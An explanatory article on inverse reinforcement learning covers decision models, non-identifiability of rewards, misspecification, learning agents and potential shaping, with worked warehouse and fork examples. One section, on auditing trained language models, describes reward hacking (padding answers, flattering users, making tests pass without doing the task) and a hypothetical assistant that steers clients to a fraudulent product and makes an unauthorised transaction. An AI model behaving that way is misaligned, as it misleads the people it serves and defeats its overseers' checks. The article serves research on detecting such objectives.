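# Inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour

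## The problem: a log of behaviour and an unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with a behaviour record, a log of the situations an agent met and the actions it took, and looks for the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 and suggested it as a way to model humans and animals. Researchers have since applied it to helicopter pilots, taxi drivers and, more recently, language models.

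### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step in surroundings that respond to it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The table illustrates these and the quantities that follow from them, using the example of a warehouse robot carrying a box along a corridor.

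| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The agent's situation, including everything that bears on what happens next | The robot is three moves from delivering its box |
| Action, a | Something the agent can do in a state | Move forward, or wait |
| Dynamics, T | The probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next | "Forward" always works on a dry floor and fails one time in ten on a wet one |
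| Policy, π | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | Always move forward when carrying a box |
| History | The sequence of states and actions so far | Loaded the box, moved forward, waited, moved forward |
| Reward function, R | A rule that gives a number to each state, action or transition | +10 for the move that delivers the box, −1 for any other step |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it comes | With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 |
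| Return | The discounted sum of rewards | Three forward moves on a dry floor: −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 |
| State value, V(s) | The expected return from state s under a given policy | Three moves away, always going forward: 6.2 |
| Action value, Q(s, a) | The expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards | Forward: 6.2. Waiting one step first: −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58 |

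One equation connects the two kinds of value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q, assuming all later choices are also optimal.

A policy of this kind depends only on the current state. If a single observation leaves out something that matters, such as whether the robot has already visited a shelf, the observer has to treat the history, or a summary of it, as the state.

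### The inverse problem

In Russell's statement of the problem, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances; measurements of its sensory inputs; and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's own body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) restated the problem for Markov decision processes. Two of its algorithms need the agent's policy for every state. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what a behaviour record contains. Ng and Russell considered this the more realistic case.

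In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the observer receives a set of state-action sequences and a Markov decision process with its reward function missing, and must find the reward function that "best explains" the sequences. Many reward functions fit any one log, so much depends on what "best" means.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the log as a list of triples of state, action and next state. A log for ordinary reinforcement learning would also record the reward received, and its absence makes the problem one of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Such logs are common outside computer science. Kang's examples include records of workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons and physicians choosing treatments. Econometricians have analysed such data for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Kang proves that their standard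 model is the same as a widely used IRL model.

### What a reward adds to a copy of the policy

An observer who only wants to reproduce an agent's behaviour does not need a reward function. They can count how often the agent took each action in each state, or train a network to predict the next action. They can also summarise the behaviour. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to turn the raw logs of AI agents into symbolic steps, then fits a probabilistic automaton, a diagram of which step tends to follow which. Its case study covers agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses. The resulting diagram is compact and useful for planning, but it describes behaviour without assigning a value to any outcome.

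Proposing a candidate reward, meaning a reward function offered to explain the log, is a stronger claim. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes in explaining IRL. In the warehouse, the reward function is more succinct than a full policy because it has only the two numbers in the table, whereas the policy needs half a million entries to cover every combination of 10,000 floor positions and 50 delivery points.

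Transfer matters more for prediction. If someone blocks an aisle, a copied policy still sends the robot into the obstacle, whereas the robot can use the reward function and the new layout to plan a detour. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable and leave the reward function intact. In their best-known example, engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features (measured properties from which they built the reward) from recordings of the pilot's flying. They then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

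An observer who knows an agent's reward function still cannot fully predict what it will do in a new environment, because the agent also acts on its beliefs about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) isolate this difficulty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the observer sees the agent's reward as well as its decisions, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.

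In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models of the disease fit every observation equally well. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, treatment 0 now succeeds for one patient in five and treatment 1 for four in five. Under the other, the rates are four in five and two in five, respectively. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which an observer can at least rule out some decision. Roughly, this is easier when the new circumstances were already common in the observed data.

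### Why infer the reward of a trained AI system

Inferring an AI system's reward from its behaviour can be useful even to the developers who chose its training reward, the signal used to train it, because they often can't tell what that signal favours. Many language models, for example, go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on that network. The developers can compute the score of any output without being able to say what earns a high one. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) presents inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one way to address this problem. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried IRL on small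 language models that they had trained to avoid toxic language, so that they could compare the inferred reward with the real one.

A system may also have learned an objective its designers did not intend. One example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits cues that raise its score without improving its work. A model may write at length because long answers are scored as accurate, agree with users because agreement is scored as helpful, or make software tests pass without completing the task. To find such habits, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from samples of the model's outputs before and after RLHF, without access to the reward model or the training logs. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) has a similar purpose but infers a probability distribution over reward functions, so that an auditor can see how uncertain the answer is.

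Outsiders usually have no access to the training reward. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm that deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The provider has the model's weights and training data, while the firm has logs, prompts and a trace of the assistant's actions, so the firm is roughly in the position of an observer with a record of behaviour.

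Anyone who applies IRL to a language model must first decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action. Joselowitz and colleagues treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. Bou and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole completion as a single action. Nothing follows that action, so the observer has no dynamics to model.

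### Three meanings of "without a model of the agent"

Inferring an agent's reward "without a model" may mean that the observer cannot see the agent's internals, assumes no rule for how it decides, or does not know the dynamics of its environment. Each of these can be true without the others.

**No access to internals** means that the observer cannot see the system's weights, activations or source code. Auditors label levels of access by colour, but they disagree about the definitions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for partial access to a system's inner workings, such as some of its activations or sampling probabilities. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has the deployment logs and prompts but not the weights. Black-box access is the lowest level in both schemes, but it normally still lets an auditor query the system.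 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts this as a strength of black-box access, since auditors can choose inputs and see how the system behaves in situations that have not yet arisen. An observer with a fixed record of behaviour cannot choose inputs.

A **decision model** is an assumed rule by which a reward function produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this rule the behavioural model and report that most IRL algorithms use one of three. Under optimality, the agent always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes better actions more often. Under causal entropy maximisation, it trades reward against keeping its choices random. An observer who would rather assume none of these still needs some other decision model, because every method requires one.

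Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "model-free" to mean **having no model of the dynamics**. Early definitions of IRL took the dynamics as known. Russell's list of inputs includes a model of the environment, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) defines the problem as learning the reward function given the dynamics and an expert's behaviour. An observer who has only a log must estimate the dynamics from the recorded transitions or find a method that does not need the dynamics.

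From here on, the observer has no access to the agent's internals. How much the observer must assume about the agent's decisions is a separate question from how much it must assume about the dynamics.

### The softmax choice rule

The decision model that recurs most often is the softmax choice rule, another name for Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

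P(aᵢ | s) = exp(β Q(s, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β Q(s, aⱼ))

The sum in the denominator covers all the actions available in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β ≥ 0 sets how consistent the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. In the warehouse example, going forward has a value of 6.2 and waiting has a value of 4.58. With those values held fixed, the robot goes forward 54% of the time at β = 0.1, 83% at β = 1, and more than 99.9% at β = 5.

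With two actions the rule takes a simpler form:

ln(P(a₁ | s) / P(a₂ | s)) = β (Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂))

Only the difference between the two values matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Bou and colleagues use this two-option form to compare pairs of completions, but write α instead of β. Kang fixes the consistency parameter at 1 and uses β for the discount factor instead.

Kang derives the softmax formula from two different accounts of the agent. In the econometricians' account, the agent always takes the best option at that moment, but each option's value includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. In the IRL account, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. With suitable scaling, both accounts give the same probability for every action in every state, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a log of states and actions. In both, the value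 of a future state also includes the effect of the shocks or the bonus, so over several steps Q can differ from the Q of an agent that only maximises reward. In a one-shot choice there is no such difference, because Q is the immediate reward.

### A log of thirty forks

The following invented log is small enough to check by hand. An agent meets 30 forks in a path and takes one of two branches at each. Its choice at one fork has no effect on later forks. At 20 of the forks, a coin and a corner are down the same branch, and the agent takes that branch every time. At the other 10, they are down different branches, and the agent goes to the corner 7 times and the coin 3 times.

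| Position of coin and corner | Forks | The agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same branch | 20 | Branch with both: 20. Other branch: 0 |
| Different branches | 10 | Corner: 7. Coin: 3 |

For each fork, the log records where the coin and the corner were and which branch the agent took. It contains no rewards, and the observer cannot inspect the agent or set up more forks.

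## Why some assumption about how the agent decides is unavoidable

An agent's actions depend on both what it is trying to achieve and how it decides what to do. A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose, and the moves can be the same in both cases. To infer a reward function from behaviour, an observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations removes the need for such an assumption.

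### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns, the reward function R and the planner p. The planner is the rule the agent actually uses to turn a reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's skill and biases. A decision model is an observer's assumption about the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

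They then assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy. The observer can therefore already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. The only remaining task is to split the policy into the right planner and reward function.

Their theorem is that behaviour alone puts no limit on the reward function. For every policy and every reward function, some planner leads from one to the other. The proof takes one line: let the planner output π whatever reward function it receives. The same problem appears in terms of probability. To work out how likely the policy would be under a given reward function, the observer needs

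P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum is over all planners. Without P(p), a view about which planners are plausible, the left-hand side has no value.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that tries to serve the agent's goals by acting on an inferred reward. The assistant's regret is the shortfall between its return and the best possible return. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour.

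Three of the compatible pairs are especially easy to construct, and they exist for any policy at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent is pursuing, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for all others | Doing exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for all others | Avoiding exactly what it does |
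| Ignores the reward function and outputs the policy | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

All three fit the log of thirty forks perfectly if each fork counts as a separate situation, but they are useless as explanations because none of them involves the coin or the corner.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They apply it to the planner and the reward function together, because an explanation with a simple reward function is still complex if it needs a very complicated planner.

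Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest description of a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A program that already has the policy needs only a few more lines to construct each of the three pairs in the table, so they come close to this minimum and are among the simplest explanations of any behaviour.

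The sensible pair, which matches people's judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong, is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person's planner would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a particular split contains information that the policy does not. This part of the argument is a conjecture about humans.

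This argument is less convincing for a simple trained agent. In the warehouse, an optimal planner and the robot's two reward numbers may well be the shortest description of its policy, which would make the sensible pair about as simple as the three in the table. Even then, if a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do their negatives. Here the negated pair is a planner that seeks the lowest return and a reward of −10 for a delivery and +1 for any other step. Adding two minus signs makes a program almost no longer, so simplicity barely separates the two pairs. To reject the negated pair, the observer has to assume that the robot's planner works towards high reward.

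Description length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a function or picking the largest value, have short programs. An observer who chose a language because it favoured the sensible pair would, in effect, be making an assumption about how the agent decides.

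### Replies, and what each one assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the inference is hopeless. They point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper does not settle how few would be enough.

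IRL methods usually fix the planner in advance, most often by assuming that the agent chooses optimally or follows the softmax choice rule. The softmax rule works badly when mistakes are systematic, because if an agent repeatedly makes the same bad choice, an observer who assumes this rule will conclude that the agent values the result.

Other researchers build known biases into the decision model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several such attempts. Evans and colleagues modelled agents with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, which describes human impatience better than a constant discount factor. Singh and colleagues allowed for different attitudes to risk. These models help only if the observer chooses the right biases.

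A third approach is to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward function in two steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method of this kind that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is itself an assumption, since a method with no initial bias towards any planner could return any of the pairs in the table.

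An observer could also treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing power in the environment that shaped the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann object that, for humans, this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. For a trained AI system, the equivalent would be to assume that it pursues its training reward, which is often what the observer wants to check.

### Noise and reward in the fork log

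Even an observer who accepts the softmax choice rule faces a smaller version of the same problem, because β and the reward function can compensate for each other. At the 10 forks where the coin and the corner were down different branches, the agent chose the corner 7 times. This gives an estimate of only one quantity:

β × (reward for corner − reward for coin) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

A consistent agent with a slight preference for corners and an erratic agent with a strong one would both choose the corner 70% of the time. The other 20 forks, where the coin and the corner were together, can separate the two:

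| Candidate reward | β | Chooses corner over coin | Chooses the branch with both | Probability of doing so 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1, coin 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.0008 |
| Corner 1, coin 0.58 | 2 | 70% | 96% | 0.44 |
| Corner 1, coin 0.83 | 5 | 70% | 99.99% | 0.998 |

An agent that cares only about corners, and is erratic enough to miss them 30% of the time, would be expected to make about six mistakes at the 20 shared forks. The observed agent made none, so these forks favour "corner 1, coin 0.58" over "corner only" by about 540 to 1. They are much weaker evidence of how valuable the coin is, favouring 0.83 over 0.58 by only 2.3 to 1.

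The 540 to 1 ratio depends on β being the same at every fork. Perhaps the agent is erratic only when both branches hold something and it has to compare them. If β is 0.85 at those forks and 3.16 at the shared ones, "corner only" also predicts 70% and 96%, and the two candidates fit equally well. We can't rule this out from the log, because any difference in behaviour between the two kinds of fork could come from the reward function or from β.

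### Which wrong decision models do harm

Real agents rarely follow any of the standard decision models exactly, so it matters how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward function. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that IRL may be a workable way to learn preferences if a slightly wrong decision model leads to a slightly wrong reward function, but that if slight errors can lead to large ones, "we should probably give up on IRL".

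Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the assumed decision rule are harmless in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, the agent uses one rule to turn its true reward function into a policy, while the observer assumes a different rule and finds a reward function that would produce the same policy under that rule. The error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred and true reward functions have the same optimal policies, and by their stricter standard if both rank all policies in the same order.

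| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax choice rule | The agent follows some other rule, but takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

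Assuming the wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward function. If the observer assumes β = 1 when the agent's β is 2, every inferred reward is twice the true one and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if β is the same in every state, which the observer could not confirm from the fork log.

If β does vary from fork to fork, the weaker standard is still met, because "corner only" and "corner 1, coin 0.58" have the same best branch at all 30 forks. Under "corner only", a wrong turn loses 1 unit of reward at either kind of fork, while under the other candidate it loses 1.58 at a shared fork and 0.42 at a separated one. An observer who only needs to know the best branch can use either candidate, but someone who has to decide which mistakes to prevent needs to know which candidate is right.

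A wrong discount factor is more serious. This example borrows its three-state layout from Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, but the numbers are invented. An agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or stop on the way for rewards of 18 on the first leg and −19 on the second. Its discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.9, and the agent goes straight there. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values the detour at 18 − 0.89 × 19 = 1.09 and expects the agent to take it. When the agent goes straight instead, the observer rejects the true reward function.

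The observer might instead settle on a reward of 0 for the first leg and 1 for the second. This detour would also be worth 0.9 to the agent, so the agent would behave the same way. It is worth 0.89 to the observer, which fits.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Almost any two reward functions picked at random are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, however small, the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. This holds for all three standard decision models.

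The same holds for errors in the dynamics. Suppose the warehouse robot's forward move on a wet floor succeeds nine times in ten, and the reward is +1 when it succeeds and −19 when it fails. The average reward is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, the same as a fixed reward of −1 per step, so the robot behaves the same way under either reward function. An observer who believes the move always succeeds would expect an average of +1 under the first and −1 under the second. Estimating the dynamics from the log reduces such errors but does not remove them.

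Small errors in the recorded policy, which any finite log leaves, can also make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate show that no decision model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward function, including the softmax rule, guarantees against this. For example, an agent with a very slight preference for corners and one with a very slight preference for coins both choose the corner about half the time, although their reward functions rank policies in opposite orders.

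These worst-case results show that a bad outcome is possible but not that it is common, and the examples rely on large rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor will usually give similar optimal policies. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong decision models caused large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them.

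An observer can exclude the troublesome cases by considering only some reward functions, such as those with few non-zero rewards. For example, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one does no harm by the weaker standard. But this works only if the agent's reward function is of the kind the observer assumes.

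### Estimating an unknown discount factor

The observer can try to estimate the discount factor along with the reward function instead of assuming it. Zheng did this for wild vervet monkeys in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), building on a method by Giwa and Lee. The monkeys chose between feeding platforms, and the candidate rewards depended on the type of food and the distance to it. When a monkey foraged alone, the best-fitting model was of a farsighted animal that valued only its preferred food. When monkeys competed, they valued immediate rewards in much the same way, but how much they valued future rewards depended on their social rank.

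The estimate of a monkey's patience depends on limiting the reward function to the short list of features. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action some chance of being taken fits the softmax rule for some reward function. This is true at every discount factor, so with no limit on the reward function, the log could not be used to infer how patient a monkey is. The best estimate can also be hard to find in practice. Zheng found that the measure of fit is neither convex nor concave, so a search can stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

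### Agents that were still learning

The standard decision models assume that the agent follows the same policy throughout the log. An agent recorded during training, or a person trying something new, will change its behaviour as it learns. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that these changes can be informative about the agent's preferences. In their simplest example, an agent picks one of two actions and receives an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action it picks, an agent that already knows this reveals nothing about its preference by its choices. An agent that is still learning tends to repeat an action that happened to produce its preferred fruit and to switch after one that did not.

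An observer who ignores the learning loses this information and may be misled. Giles and Chan tested this in a small grid world with 25 candidate rewards, where a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 recorded attempts by a learning agent, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability only slightly above 4%. The early attempts misled this observer most. Observers who allowed for learning usually did well, even if they were wrong about some details of the learning algorithm.

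*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can be sure of recovering about the rewards of two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner can make any mistakes, as long as its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. A softmax learner applies the softmax choice rule to its estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values.

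If the agent is a no-regret learner, the observer can recover the best action by predicting that the agent's latest action is the best one. When the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, with no changing state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall with this method is at most 1 more than the agent's.

The observer cannot determine the sizes of the rewards from the log. Suppose the learner takes the same action every time. It has no regret if that action is the only one with a reward, or if all actions have the same reward. The log is identical in both cases, so the observer's estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the log is.

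A softmax learner reveals more because it keeps taking inferior actions, and how often it takes them depends on how much worse they are. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each frequency and divides it by β. Subtracting one action's result from another's gives an estimate of the difference between their rewards, as at the separated forks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate. If the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. In problems with several states, the method recovers action values instead of rewards. The observer has to know β, and the bound is weak for actions the learner rarely takes. The method also needs at least one example of every action. At the 20 shared forks, the agent never took the empty branch, so the estimated difference would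 be infinite. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can also closely match a softmax learner's choice probabilities.

The order of the choices in the fork log could show whether the agent was learning. If it chose the coin at the first three separated forks and the corner at the other seven, it may have been finding out that it prefers corners. Under a fixed softmax rule, every order of three coin choices and seven corner choices is equally likely, so the chance that all three coin choices come first is 1 in 120. If the agent was learning, the 7 to 3 split would not measure how much more it values the corner once it has finished learning.

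### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer may have logs from several agents that share a goal but make different mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the observer to state the largest amount by which each agent's return could fall short of the best possible, instead of modelling how the agents make mistakes. Each of these bounds rules out the reward functions under which that agent would have fallen further short. The reward functions that remain, called the feasible set, are all those compatible with the behaviour and the bounds. Adding more agents can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

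None of the agents has to be nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the one an optimal agent would give, provided that the agents' skills together cover enough of the task and the stated limits are close to how far each agent really falls short. In one test, up to 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one. The researchers measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method based on a softmax-like decision model, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

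They also trained a reward-like score on top of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using examples of arithmetic with five software tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made errors with the other four. With all five demonstrators, the new method scored the correct answer above a slightly wrong one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL did so only 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing, because it gives high scores to whatever is common in the data, and most tool calls there were wrong.

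Kim and colleagues call their approach "model-free", but the stated limits on the agents' shortfall are still assumptions about how well the agents decide. For example, the limits exclude an agent that works against its own reward function, because its shortfall would be too large. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how robust the results are.

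In the fork log, the range of possible rewards depends on the limit. Suppose the rewards for the corner and the coin are non-negative and add up to 1. If the agent loses at most 0.05 per fork on average, the corner's reward can be from 0.39 to 0.75, which rules out "corner only". If the limit is 0.1, the range is 0.29 to 1, which allows "corner only". Both ranges include rewards under which the coin is worth more than the corner.

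## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer has the right decision model, knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and has a log long enough to show exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state it visits. Many reward functions still fit the behaviour, even though there are no errors from a wrong decision model or a short log.

### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed decision model. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace the idea to Metelli and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that an algorithm should return all the reward functions that fit instead of picking one. If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, a reward function R belongs to the set when

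J(π, R) = max J(π′, R)

where π is the agent's policy, J is the expected return from the start, and the maximum is over all policies π′. For a softmax agent, R belongs to the set when the softmax rule applied to R gives exactly the observed probabilities.

The table lists some ways to change a reward function that is already in the set.

| Change to the reward function | Optimal agent | Softmax agent with known β |
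|---|---|---|
| Replace every reward with zero | Still fits | Fits only if the agent chooses at random |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Still fits | Changes the choice probabilities |
| Add the same number to every reward | Still fits | Still fits |
| Potential shaping | Still fits | Still fits |
| Make the actions the agent rejects even worse | Still fits | Changes the choice probabilities |
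| Change rewards in states the agent never visits | Still fits, unless a visit becomes worthwhile | Still fits, but the agent visits every state it can reach |

If an observer assumes only that the agent is optimal, the zero reward function fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. The observer can rule it out by also assuming that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. All actions are tied under zero reward, so an agent that always picks the same one must have a different reward. Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that without this second assumption, an optimal agent's policy does not even determine which other policies are optimal.

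Scaling the rewards changes how a softmax agent behaves. In the fork log, doubling both rewards would raise the agent's preference for corners from 70% to 84%. However, an observer who does not know β could still explain the 70% preference with doubled rewards by halving β.

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every return by c / (1 − γ), but only if the rewards continue forever. Suppose the warehouse robot's task ends when it delivers the box, and adding 3 to each reward gives it 2 for an ordinary step and 13 for a delivery. Delivering in three moves then has a return of 2 + 1.8 + 10.53 = 14.33, while waiting forever has a return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot would never deliver. To keep its behaviour the same, the observer would have to treat "delivered" as a state that gives a reward of 3 at every step forever.

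### Potential shaping

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, an agent can move along a chain of states from A to B to C, where the task ends. It has a discount factor of 0.9, and its reward function R pays 1 for entering C and 0 for anything else. Setting Φ(B) = 5, and Φ = 0 elsewhere, gives the following rewards:

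| Move | R | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The return from A is the same under R and the shaped reward, although an observer who took the shaped numbers at face value would conclude that the agent wants to reach B and dislikes going on to C. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under R and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped reward. The agent also gains nothing by going back and forth between A and B, because the round trip is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

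Starting from B, going straight to C is worth 1 under R and −4 under the shaped reward. Waiting one step first is worth 0.9 under R and −0.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.1 under the shaped reward. Waiting lowers the return by 0.1 under both rewards, so the agent has the same reason to move on.

The general proof adds up the extra terms along a path. Each intermediate state's potential appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers every return from a state by that state's potential, whatever the agent does next. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −c / (1 − γ) in every state.

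### What a softmax agent's behaviour determines

For a softmax agent with known β, potential shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity. Let R(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same softmax policy if and only if there is a function Φ such that, for every state and action,

R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

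Kang credits this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for econometric models in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for IRL in 2021. Their agents are the ones whose values include random shocks or a bonus for unpredictability. Skalse, working with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, proved the same for agents that apply the softmax rule to ordinary optimal values. The argument has three steps:

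1. The ratio of two actions' probabilities fixes the difference between their values. Two reward functions therefore give the same policy exactly when, in each state, all the action values differ by the same amount: Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + B(s).
2. If every action value in a state rises by B(s), the value of the state also rises by B(s). This is true whether the state's value is that of its best action or also includes the shocks or the bonus.
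3. Rearranging the equation that connects the two kinds of value gives R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The two rewards therefore differ by B(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) B(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −B.

In the other direction, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), and this cancels out of the softmax formula.

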